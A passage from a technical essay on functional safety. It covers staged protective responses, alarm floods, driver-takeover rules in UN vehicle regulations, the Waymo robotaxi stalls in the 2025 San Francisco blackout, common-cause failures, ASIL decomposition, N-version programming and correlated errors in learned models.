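| 2% | 20 | 6 | 20 | Slow |
| 5% | 50 | 12 | 20 | Slow |
| 15% | 150 | 32 | 20 | Stop |

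Each threshold is the value of p at which two actions have the same expected loss. The expected loss is 1000p for continuing, 2 + 200p for slowing and 20 for stopping. Slowing therefore has a lower expected loss than continuing when p exceeds 2/800, or 0.25%, and stopping has a lower expected loss than slowing when p exceeds 18/200, or 9%. Without the option of slowing, the car should stop when p exceeds 20/1000, or 2%.

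Adding the intermediate stage therefore makes the first response eight times more sensitive and the car less ready to stop. The benefit is largest at 2%, where the expected loss is 6 for slowing and 20 for either alternative. The stage would not be worth having if a lorry close behind raised the disruption from slowing on this road above 16, since one of the other two actions would then always have a lower expected loss.

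All of this assumes that p is calibrated, meaning that when the software estimates 1%, the hazard is real about 1% of the time. If the software reports 0.2% when the true figure is 2%, the car continues at an expected loss of 20 when it could have slowed at a loss of 6. Calibration matters most at the low probabilities near the first threshold, where it is also hardest to check. Showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is real in less than 0.25% of a given class of cases takes about 1,200 hazard-free cases from that class. A threshold tuned on dry roads may also be wrong in fog.

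A second objection is that the action with the lowest expected cost may still be unacceptably risky. Suppose a car meets a situation with p = 0.2% once a year, and each real hazard that it drives into causes a serious injury. Continuing has an expected cost of 2, against 2.4 for slowing down, but it causes one serious injury per 500 car-years. If the tolerable limit is one per 1,000, the car has to slow down, which reduces the rate to one per 2,500. Averaging the costs also hides the fact that the passengers save time while the person in the road bears the risk. It is sounder to rule out the actions that exceed the tolerable-risk limit first, and then choose the one with the lowest expected cost from the rest.

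Waiting can also change p. Another half-second of sensor data may show that the object is a plastic bag, but it leaves half a second less for stopping. A car that stops only when p reaches 9% therefore also needs a time limit that forces a decision while stopping is still possible.

### What an alarm response is worth

When an alarm sounds on the pressure vessel, the operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose the right action and carry it out before the trip acts. Analysts usually assume that the operator fails to do this once in ten demands. That is a cautious figure for a trained person with a clear alarm, a simple task and enough time, but the actual failure rate can be much higher without those conditions.

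Time is the easiest of them to check. If fouled cooling raises the pressure by 0.05 bar a minute, the operator has 20 minutes between the alarm at 9.5 bar and the trip at 10.5 bar. If a feed stuck open raises it by 3 bar a minute, the operator has 20 seconds, which is too little time to respond. If half of all control failures are this fast, the alarm response fails in about 55% of cases. In the earlier layer of protection analysis, the frequency of ruptures without the trip would then rise from 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The trip would need a PFDavg of about 0.0009, which is SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

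The operator must also be able to pick out the alarm that matters. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant while the operators tried to keep it running. The liquid eventually entered a flare line not designed for it and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the disturbance began. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

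In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms. Under EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guideline on alarms, up to ten in the ten minutes after a major upset counts as manageable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that warnings of the real problem were lost among the others. It recommended that plants make safety-critical alarms distinguishable, limit the total to what an operator can monitor, and not depend on a response to a control system alarm for their ultimate safety.

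Alarm floods undermine the 1-in-10 figure, and better training can't fully correct this. Suppose an operator misses 5.8% of important alarms on a quiet day and 90% during a flood. If 5% of the important alarms come during floods, the average is the assumed 10%. But the disturbances that endanger the vessel also set off floods. If half of the important alarms come during floods, the operator misses about 48% of them, and the demand rate on the trip is nearly five times what its designers expected. The analyst therefore needs the failure probability under the conditions in which the alarm will sound, rather than an average over the operator's working year.

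Designers can make a correct operator response more likely by suppressing alarms that merely follow from another alarmed event, so that a stopped pump does not also produce alarms for low flow, low pressure and low level. Each suppression rule can hide a real problem, so it needs the same review as any other change to protection. Where the operator's action is simple and always the same, automating it is often better.

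### Drivers who have to take over

Two UN vehicle regulations detail how a car should escalate its requests to a driver. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the driver may stop watching the road. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance at Level 2, where the driver must keep watching the road.

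Under Regulation 157, the car monitors whether the driver is still available, using signs such as blinking and deliberate movements.

| Event | Timing | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The driver no longer appears available | At once | A distinctive warning |
| The warning continues without a reaction | After 15 seconds at most | A transition demand, which tells the driver to take over |
| The transition demand continues | At most 4 seconds after it starts | A stronger demand, including vibration or another signal that the driver can feel |
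| The driver still does not take over | No earlier than 10 seconds after the demand starts | The car begins a manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition |

The manoeuvre is meant to slow the vehicle at no more than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h would take about 9 seconds and 160 metres.

The timeout makes this a much better use of a human than the alarms at Milford Haven. If the driver is asleep, the car moves to the next stage when the time runs out. But at 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres during a 10-second demand, and it has to drive itself safely the whole way. The ten seconds are therefore useful when the car can predict that it will soon need help, as with a motorway exit or a gradual loss of visibility. A car that has lost most of its sensors can't drive safely for another ten seconds, so the regulation permits it to start the manoeuvre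 immediately after a severe failure.

Regulation 171 sets shorter times, since the driver is supposed to be watching already. If the driver looks away for 5 seconds, the car has to prompt them to look back at the road, and it must make the prompt more insistent within another 3 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car signals them to take direct control, and finally it slows to a stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 180 metres before the first prompt. Over that distance, nobody may be looking for a hazard the system has missed, such as a stopped vehicle it does not recognise. The escalation deals with a driver whose attention wanders, but it can't protect people from a hazard that arrives during those first 5 seconds.

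Under both regulations, the system measures signs of attention, such as gaze and hand contact, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The prompts also lose their effect if they come too often, and drivers may learn to satisfy the monitor without paying attention.

### The San Francisco blackout

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so its operator may use remote staff for difficult decisions. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected up to 130,000 customers and described cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

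The cars belonged to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. A Waymo car treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The outage also caused a surge of confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed replies. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

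SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives a less favourable picture in its account of a hearing on 2 March 2026. During the blackout, more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and taxis obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The cars stalled because of how Waymo had designed the human stage, although thousands of dark signals would certainly have slowed traffic even without robotaxis. Waymo apologised for the disruption, having earlier attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage.

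A stage that depends on remote operators can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day 10 requests arrive each minute, and most cars get a prompt reply. In a blackout 60 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 20 cars a minute for as long as the surge lasts. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an operator. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it had for its fleet, so outsiders can't work out how close to capacity it normally runs.

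The stalled cars made the problem worse. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate case. Waymo's later changes include a way to prioritise operational problems.

The threshold for asking for help should rise with the length of the queue, because a longer wait increases the cost of asking. Take the costs from the earlier example, and suppose that each minute in the lane costs 1 and the remote operator always makes the right decision. With a wait of 30 seconds, asking costs 0.5, which is less than the cost of continuing when p exceeds 0.05%. With a wait of 15 minutes, asking costs 15. Crossing slowly costs 2 + 200p, which is less than 15 until p reaches 6.5%. If a car uses its quiet-day threshold during a blackout, when the queue is long, it will ask for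 help far too often.

Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they can more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue of requests to remote staff, but the cars will also make crossings without the human check they would previously have requested. Whether that is safer depends on how often remote staff prevented mistakes, a figure Waymo has not published.

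During the blackout, Waymo also used a fleet-wide stage. It paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves. A company could trigger such a stage when the queue reaches a set length, before most of the cars have stopped in traffic. It would lose some journeys on days when the queue would have cleared by itself.

### Returning to normal

A staged response also needs rules for leaving each stage. At a limit of 100 km/h, the train's computer applies the service brake above 105.5 km/h. If it also released the brake at 105.5, small changes in the measured speed would switch the brake on and off. ETCS avoids this by holding the brake until the train is back at the permitted speed of 100. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. The overspeed and warning indications also last until the train is back at 100.

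The gap between the two thresholds has to be wider than the normal fluctuation in the measurement. If a speed reading varies by 1 km/h either way, a gap of less than 2 km/h could still let the brake oscillate. But a gap can also be too wide. If the automated car slows down at p = 0.25% and returns to full speed only when p falls to 0.05%, it is still driving slowly at p = 0.1%, at an expected cost of 2.2 instead of 1. Another method is to require the safe reading to last for some time, such as ten seconds, which also deals with a brief loss of sensor data.

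The emergency brake has a stricter release rule. Once the computer has applied it, it stays on until the train has stopped, unless national rules allow its release once the train has slowed to the permitted speed. The rule is stricter because a train that reaches the emergency threshold has usually passed through the earlier stages without slowing down enough. The driver may be ill or the service brake may be faulty, and either problem may remain after the train slows. If the emergency brake came on only because the computer had no connection to the service brake, the service brake's release rule applies.

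Many process plants also require a manual reset. After the vessel's trip has closed the feed valve, the pressure falls below 10.5 bar within minutes, but the faulty control that caused the rise may still be stuck open. An automatic reset would reopen the feed and repeat the sequence. A manual reset gives the operator a reason to find the cause first, though a hurried operator can press the button without looking. Regulation 157 has an equivalent for cars. After a manoeuvre to a standstill, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the automated system until they have restarted the vehicle.

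Manual resets bring back the problem of capacity, because one person can safely check one stopped car, but a fault or blackout that stops a thousand cars at once requires a thousand resets. Latching is therefore best kept for faults whose cause the equipment can't check itself. A car that stopped only because a traffic light lost power could follow a rule that lets it resume when it has positive evidence that the junction is clear.

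### The cost of spurious trips

A spurious trip is a protective action taken without a real demand. At two air leaks per million hours, the vessel's feed valve closes needlessly about once in 57 years, but a plant with 200 such valves would have three or four needless shutdowns a year.

Each shutdown interrupts production and can also make an accident more likely. Plants are often more dangerous while they are stopping and starting than while they run steadily, because temperatures and pressures change and people have to intervene more. If each needless shutdown of the vessel had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an accident as bad as a rupture, one needless shutdown every 57 years would add about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents a year, more than a third of the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that the company tolerates. With a more sensitive trip that acted needlessly once every ten years, the figure would be 10⁻⁶, twice the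 tolerable frequency, so the vessel would not be safe enough even if the trip never missed a demand.

Integrity levels do not account for spurious trips. PFDavg and PFH measure only failures to act, and the safe failure fraction even improves as spurious trips become more common. Under IEC 61511, designers specify a maximum spurious trip rate separately.

People also respond to nuisance trips by switching off the protection. If operators bypass the vessel's trip for 1% of the time, or three to four days a year, its failure probability rises from 0.0044 to about 0.014, and it drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guideline includes periodic reviews of overrides and of how often demands occur, both of which can reveal this decline.

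In a car, false alarms are hard to avoid because the system makes so many decisions. A pedestrian detector that examines the road ten times a second makes about 11 million decisions in a year of 300 driving hours. If it is wrong once in a million times when nobody is there, it will produce about 11 false detections a year. Under the earlier rating, someone steps out close ahead about 12 times a year, and the driver usually brakes without help. Most of the system's interventions could therefore be false, even at this low error rate.

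Requiring three detections in a row would remove nearly all of these errors if they were independent, but often they are not. A shadow that looks like a person in one image will probably look like one in the next. The extra images also take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. When the pedestrian stepped out 15 metres ahead, the car had only 2 metres to spare, so with this delay it would not stop in time.

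## Independence between channels and the splitting of integrity levels

When the vessel's alarm shares the trip's sensor, a single channel does not meet the trip's PFDavg target of 0.0005, so designers add a second channel with its own sensor, computer and valve. Either channel can then stop the feed. The benefit depends on how often a single cause disables both channels.

### Two trip channels

A common-cause failure is one cause that disables two or more channels meant to back each other up. The springs in both valves may come from the same bad batch, or a technician may reassemble both valves incorrectly on the same afternoon. Engineers often represent all such causes by a single number, β, which is the fraction of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives this formula for a pair:

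PFDavg = (λT)²/3 + β × λT/2.

λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures in one channel, and T is the time between proof tests. The term (λT)²/3 is the average probability that both channels have failed separately since the last test. The other term is the single channel's PFDavg multiplied by the fraction of failures that the channels share. The formula slightly overstates the total because λ in the first term still includes the shared failures.

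With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test, independent failures contribute 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the pair's average probability of failure on demand. If there were no common causes, the pair would be about 170 times less likely to fail on demand than one channel. If β is 10%, shared failures add 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, which brings the total to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. Common causes account for 94% of that total, and the pair is only about nine times less likely to fail than one channel. The pair meets the target of 5 × 10⁻⁴ but would miss it if β were above 11%.

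Adding a third channel helps much less than independence would suggest.

| Arrangement | PFDavg, no common cause | PFDavg, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Two channels, either can act | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, any one can act | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three channels, two must agree | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last column uses the Norwegian guideline's correction factors, which halve the shared term when any one of three channels can act and double it when two must agree. Plants still use two-out-of-three voting because it prevents one faulty sensor from shutting down production.

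Engineers rarely have enough failure data to measure β directly. Part 6 of IEC 61508 provides a checklist that scores factors such as physical separation, diversity and maintenance. For sensors and valves, the score converts to a β of 1% to 10%. At 1%, the pair's PFDavg would be 7 × 10⁻⁵, in the SIL 4 range, so a judgement about shared causes can matter more than the failure rate.

The formula also leaves out design mistakes, such as setting both pressure sensors to the wrong range. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore have separate rules for how much credit a design gets for redundancy against systematic failures.

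### Splitting an ASIL

In ISO 26262, the rule is called ASIL decomposition. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant requirements, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to independent elements. An ASIL D requirement can be split in three ways.

| Split | Notation | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| C and A | C(D) + A(D) | A main channel with a simpler backup |
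| B and B | B(D) + B(D) | Two comparable channels |
| D and QM | D(D) + QM(D) | A strict check on a component that earns no credit |

The letter in brackets is the original ASIL. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels in each split add up to 4. Adding levels this way resembles multiplying failure probabilities, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

The brackets also show that some obligations stay at the original level. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, explains that the method deals with systematic failures and does not lower the hardware targets for random ones. For example, according to the consultancy FS Micro, a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement has no safety requirements for systematic failures but must still meet the ASIL D hardware targets. *ASIL Decomposition* adds that engineers have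 not always applied the method as the standard intended.

Suppose a car brakes automatically only when its camera and radar agree, and designers split the ASIL D goal of preventing false braking between the two sensors. Each might receive B(D), since either can prevent a false stop. But requiring agreement provides redundancy only for that goal. In a driverless taxi, where braking for pedestrians is also ASIL D, a third sensor and a two-out-of-three vote would provide some redundancy for both goals.

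Before claiming a split, engineers must carry out a dependent-failure analysis. exida's *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms* describes this as checking whether a single event or cause could violate the safety goal through elements that should be independent. The analysis covers common causes, such as a shared power supply, clock, compiler or misunderstood specification, and cascading failures, in which a fault in one element spreads to the other, as when one program overwrites the other's memory. If engineers cannot assign the requirements to sufficiently independent elements, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Two ASIL B channels meant to meet an ASIL D requirement would then both have to be redeveloped to ASIL D.

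The corresponding rule in IEC 61508 uses systematic capability. If two elements each have a systematic capability of N, and the safety function fails only when both have a systematic fault, designers may treat the combination as having a capability of N + 1. Two sensors with a capability of 2 can support a SIL 3 function if a common-cause analysis shows that they are sufficiently independent. Designers may claim this increase only once, so adding more of these sensors cannot raise the capability to 4. The rule partly addresses the complaint in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter that designers get no credit for making programs deliberately different.

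Neither standard sets a maximum for the fraction of systematic failures that two channels may share. An assessor has to judge whether different teams, tools or methods make the channels different enough.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the early 1980s, engineers had not yet established whether developing programs separately makes them fail independently. They had proposed N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 already had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps.

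*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

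The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the average program failing in about 700 of a million cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two of the 1,255, eight programs failed together.

The shared faults occurred at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson judged that the specification had caused none of the shared faults.

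Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson's development process had been too casual and their testing inadequate. They cited their own experiment, in which only one identical pair appeared among 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, whose results were also inconsistent with independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports that work, and its authors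 include both Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly.

Knight and Leveson made the stronger case about independence, but their data also support the weaker claim that diversity improves reliability. Majority voting failed about 40 times in a million, averaged over all possible groups of three programs, compared with 700 times for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one.

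*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected under independence. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The excess of shared failures was smaller than in 1986, but voting helped less. The average group of three failed in nearly a third of the 429 cases, so when programs failed together, many must have failed at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes another study, by Nogueira and colleagues, in which voting among five AI-written programs achieved less than half of the gain expected under independence. Both studies are preprints.

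### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all programs that the programmers might write that fail on input x. If θ has an average of p and a variance of σ² over the inputs that occur in use, then one randomly chosen program fails with probability p, and

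probability that two programs both fail = p² + σ².

The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard, two programs fail together once in a million inputs. If instead 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, p is unchanged but two programs fail together once in 10,000 inputs.

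The same effect appears in the formula for the pair of valves. Squaring the single channel's average would give (λT)²/4, but the correct term is (λT)²/3. Both valves are most likely to be in a failed state just before their shared test, so the months before a test raise both failure probabilities together, as hard inputs do. Testing the valves at different times would reduce this effect.

Voting can even make failure more likely. On an input where 60% of programs fail, a majority vote among three programs fails about 65% of the time.

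*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory and shows that using different development methods reduces the probability of simultaneous failure. A covariance then replaces the variance and measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. The pair can do better than independence would predict if the hard inputs differ enough, but keeping the teams apart is not sufficient to achieve this.

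### Shared errors between learned models

Learned components can fail together even when they share no code or hardware. Two networks may both fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair, for example, because wheelchair users were rare in both sets of training data. A dependent-failure analysis that looks only for shared parts would miss this.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

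Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This rate does not provide a value for β, because it does not measure how often both are wrong. It still matters for redundancy, because comparing two channels does not reveal an error when both make the same one. One pair of models from different companies agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both answered incorrectly, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee diversity.

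Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, provide evidence closer to the automatic brake. They ran object detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections. From their results, one can calculate the average share of one detector's errors that a second detector also makes.

| Pair | Both wrong | Share of errors in common |
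|---|---|---|
| One detector, two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 80% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR (different architectures) | 9.6% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD (the least overlap between two detectors) | 7.1% | 36% |

If the detectors failed independently, the share in the last column would be just under 20%, the error rate of a typical detector. With five different detectors, all five were wrong 4.4% of the time, compared with 9.7% for one detector using five camera positions. These are best cases, because they assume the system always picks the right answer when the detectors disagree. In practice, the five cameras together gave less accurate detection than the centre camera alone under all three voting rules tested.

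The simulation covered one virtual town and included objects other than pedestrians close to the car, so the percentages may be quite different for the errors that matter most for braking. But it is plausible that changing the architecture helps more than moving the camera. This ordering matches the theory, because changing the architecture does more to change which objects are hard.

### Whether diversity can justify a split

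If one channel misses a fraction p of pedestrians, and the other misses a share s of those same pedestrians, both miss a fraction p × s. Adding the second channel therefore reduces the miss rate by a factor of 1/s. With 36% of misses in common, that factor is less than three. The SIL bands are a factor of ten apart, so claiming one level higher seems to require that the channels share no more than about 10% of their dangerous errors. A split of ASIL D into two ASIL B channels should probably meet at least the same standard, although ISO 26262 gives no such figure.

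Different architectures alone do not appear to come close to this. Further training may not help either, because it tends to remove the easy errors and leave the hard ones. That would be consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree more with each other.

Different training data can remove errors caused by one team's labelling rules or choice of cities. But events that are rare on the road, such as a person lying in a lane, will be rare in both sets unless the developers look for them.

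The case for independence is stronger when the channels use different sensors, because physics gives a reason to expect that different inputs will be hard for each. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar, while a pedestrian who reflects radar weakly may be clearly visible to the camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts this for isolated conditions such as glare but warns that redundancy can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor. Training can also make the channels' errors dependent. If developers label the radar data automatically from the camera images, the radar network may learn to ignore people the camera missed.

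The ISO and IEC technical report on artificial intelligence, reproduced by the Bureau of Indian Standards, recommends combining redundancy with diversity in teams, labelling rules, training data, sensing and AI technology. Where designers rely on redundant networks, it calls for verification, validation and simulation to show that the networks have no common-cause failures. Tests cannot fully prove this, and a simulator can reveal only the shared failures that its scenes can trigger.

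A limit of 10% is easier to test. If engineers find 29 pedestrians that one channel missed, and the other channel detected all of them, they can be 95% confident that the second channel misses less than 10% of the pedestrians the first one misses. Finding 29 misses takes about 29,000 encounters if the first channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Testing the pair directly for a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would take almost the same number, so a claim of independence that rests only on tests saves no testing. The number grows quickly for better channels, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need.

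A pedestrian whom both channels miss leaves no detection in either channel's log, so records from cars in service are least likely to include the most important cases. To find these cases, engineers need a separate reference, such as people reviewing the raw recordings or an additional sensor on test cars.

A list of differences between two learned channels is not enough to justify a B(D) + B(D) split. The split might be defensible with different sensors, separately labelled data and a measured share of dangerous errors, but the published measurements do not yet support it. The D(D) + QM(D) split is easier to justify when a supervisor can meet ASIL D by itself, because the safety case then only has to show that the learned component does not disable the supervisor.

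## What functional safety assumes about components, and which assumptions learned systems break

A car's pedestrian detector is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, are set during training. Engineers normally freeze the weights before release, so the same camera image then gives the same output every time. A common explanation for why learned components are hard to certify is that neural networks are not deterministic, but this is mostly wrong for the pedestrian detector.

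### What determinism means

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on artificial intelligence, notes that many trained systems are deterministic in the sense that they are repeatable. Their outputs only seem probabilistic, because the environment has far more possible states than anyone can check. The detector is still not predictable. An engineer who knows that the vessel's trip closes the valve at 10.5 bar also knows what it will do at 10.7 bar, but nobody can work out from the detector's millions of weights whether it will recognise a person carrying a mattress.

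Repeatability is useful because it helps engineers test fixes. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, they can replay the recording to reproduce the failure and check whether a change fixes it. But a repeatable component can still be dangerous. A pressure sensor set to the wrong range, for example, fails the same way on every demand.

Language models are a partial exception. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly they choose each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so its answers should be repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses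 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The answers differed because the server's load varied. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen, and the texts then diverge. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a deterministic version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26 seconds.

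Engineers can therefore make even language models repeatable, though doing so involves a trade-off. A detector that runs on its own computer in a car, with a fixed number of images per batch, avoids this particular cause of varying outputs.

### Six premises

The requirements of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 depend on assumptions about components, which the standards rarely state in one place. The pressure trip meets all these assumptions reasonably well.

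| Premise | What depends on it | The pressure trip |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is fully specified | Checking each design step against the one before | "Close the feed valve when the pressure reaches 10.5 bar" |
| A failure traces to a correctable cause | The treatment of software failures as systematic | A wrong sensor range, which an engineer can correct |
| Failure modes can be listed | Failure analysis and the hardware caps on a SIL | The valve sticks open, sticks shut or leaks |
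| Nearby inputs behave alike | Tests of boundaries and representative values | A test at 10.60 bar is good evidence about 10.61 |
| Operating conditions match those tested | Claims based on tests or past use | The plant's pressure range is known |
| The component stays fixed after release | Validation of a particular version | The program changes only when an engineer changes it |

The pedestrian detector does not break all six, and some of them fail only in part.

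### Can anyone specify a pedestrian?

Both standards follow a V-shaped development process. Engineers refine safety goals into detailed requirements on the way down, and test the product against those requirements on the way up. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that this works only if the requirements completely describe what each component must do. Otherwise engineers cannot trace the component's behaviour back to the hazard in a safety argument.

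"Identify pedestrians" is a complete high-level requirement, and engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. At the next level down, however, they must specify which images contain a pedestrian. A list of shapes and sizes will leave out a person in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume or someone bending over to tie a shoelace. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules can only partly define such human categories, and that people also rely on examples. If so, engineers use machine learning because they cannot write a complete specification, however careful they are.

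The training set takes the place of the specification, but a million labelled images give the correct output only for those images. The requirement to close the valve at 10.5 bar covers every pressure above 10.5, including pressures nobody has tried. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, add that training is no substitute for verification, because it fits the model to the same examples that stand in for the specification.

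Machine-safety standards offer one way to avoid the problem. The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions IEC 61496, which covers devices such as light curtains (rows of light beams across the opening of a machine). Under that standard, engineers break the detection of a person down into measurable requirements, such as sensor readings within a stated tolerance, and can trace these whatever technology the device uses. This works because a press can stop for any object above a certain size, so the device never has to recognise a person. A car that braked hard for every plastic bag, however, would repeatedly violate its ASIL D goal of preventing false braking.

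Partial specifications help a little. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall, which would let a simple program reject some false detections. A rule like this cannot recover a pedestrian the detector missed.

Ordinary software does not fully meet the premise either, and critics of SILs have traced many accidents to flawed requirements. But a reviewer can read a written requirement and object if it is wrong, whereas nobody can notice that a training set has too few examples of wheelchairs just by reading through it, unless they already suspect a shortage and count them.

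### Causes that engineers can correct

A learned component's failure to detect pedestrians fits IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure quite well. The cause might be incorrect labels, too few training examples or an unsuitable network, and engineers can change any of these and retrain.

Developers usually can't confine the effects of a change to a learned model. In conventional safety software, each measure against a hazard is normally separate, so an engineer can check it without rechecking the others. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, learned models lack this separation. Training data added to deal with one risk can affect how the model deals with another, and nobody can test the influence of each set of examples on its own. Salay and colleagues also note that training can produce a different model from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier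 safety assessment.

Suppose, for illustration, that wheelchair users make up 0.5% of the people a car meets, and that the detector misses 20% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Its overall miss rate is 0.20%. Engineers add wheelchair images and retrain the detector, which now misses only 2% of wheelchair users. If the same retraining raises the miss rate for everyone else from 0.1% to 0.2%, the overall rate rises slightly, to 0.21%, even though the engineers corrected the cause they found.

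They might still accept the new version because it spreads the risk more fairly, but they can decide only after retesting the whole detector. For a learned component, "correct the cause" is therefore close to "build a new component", and the premise holds only if a correction can involve that much work.

### Listing the ways to fail

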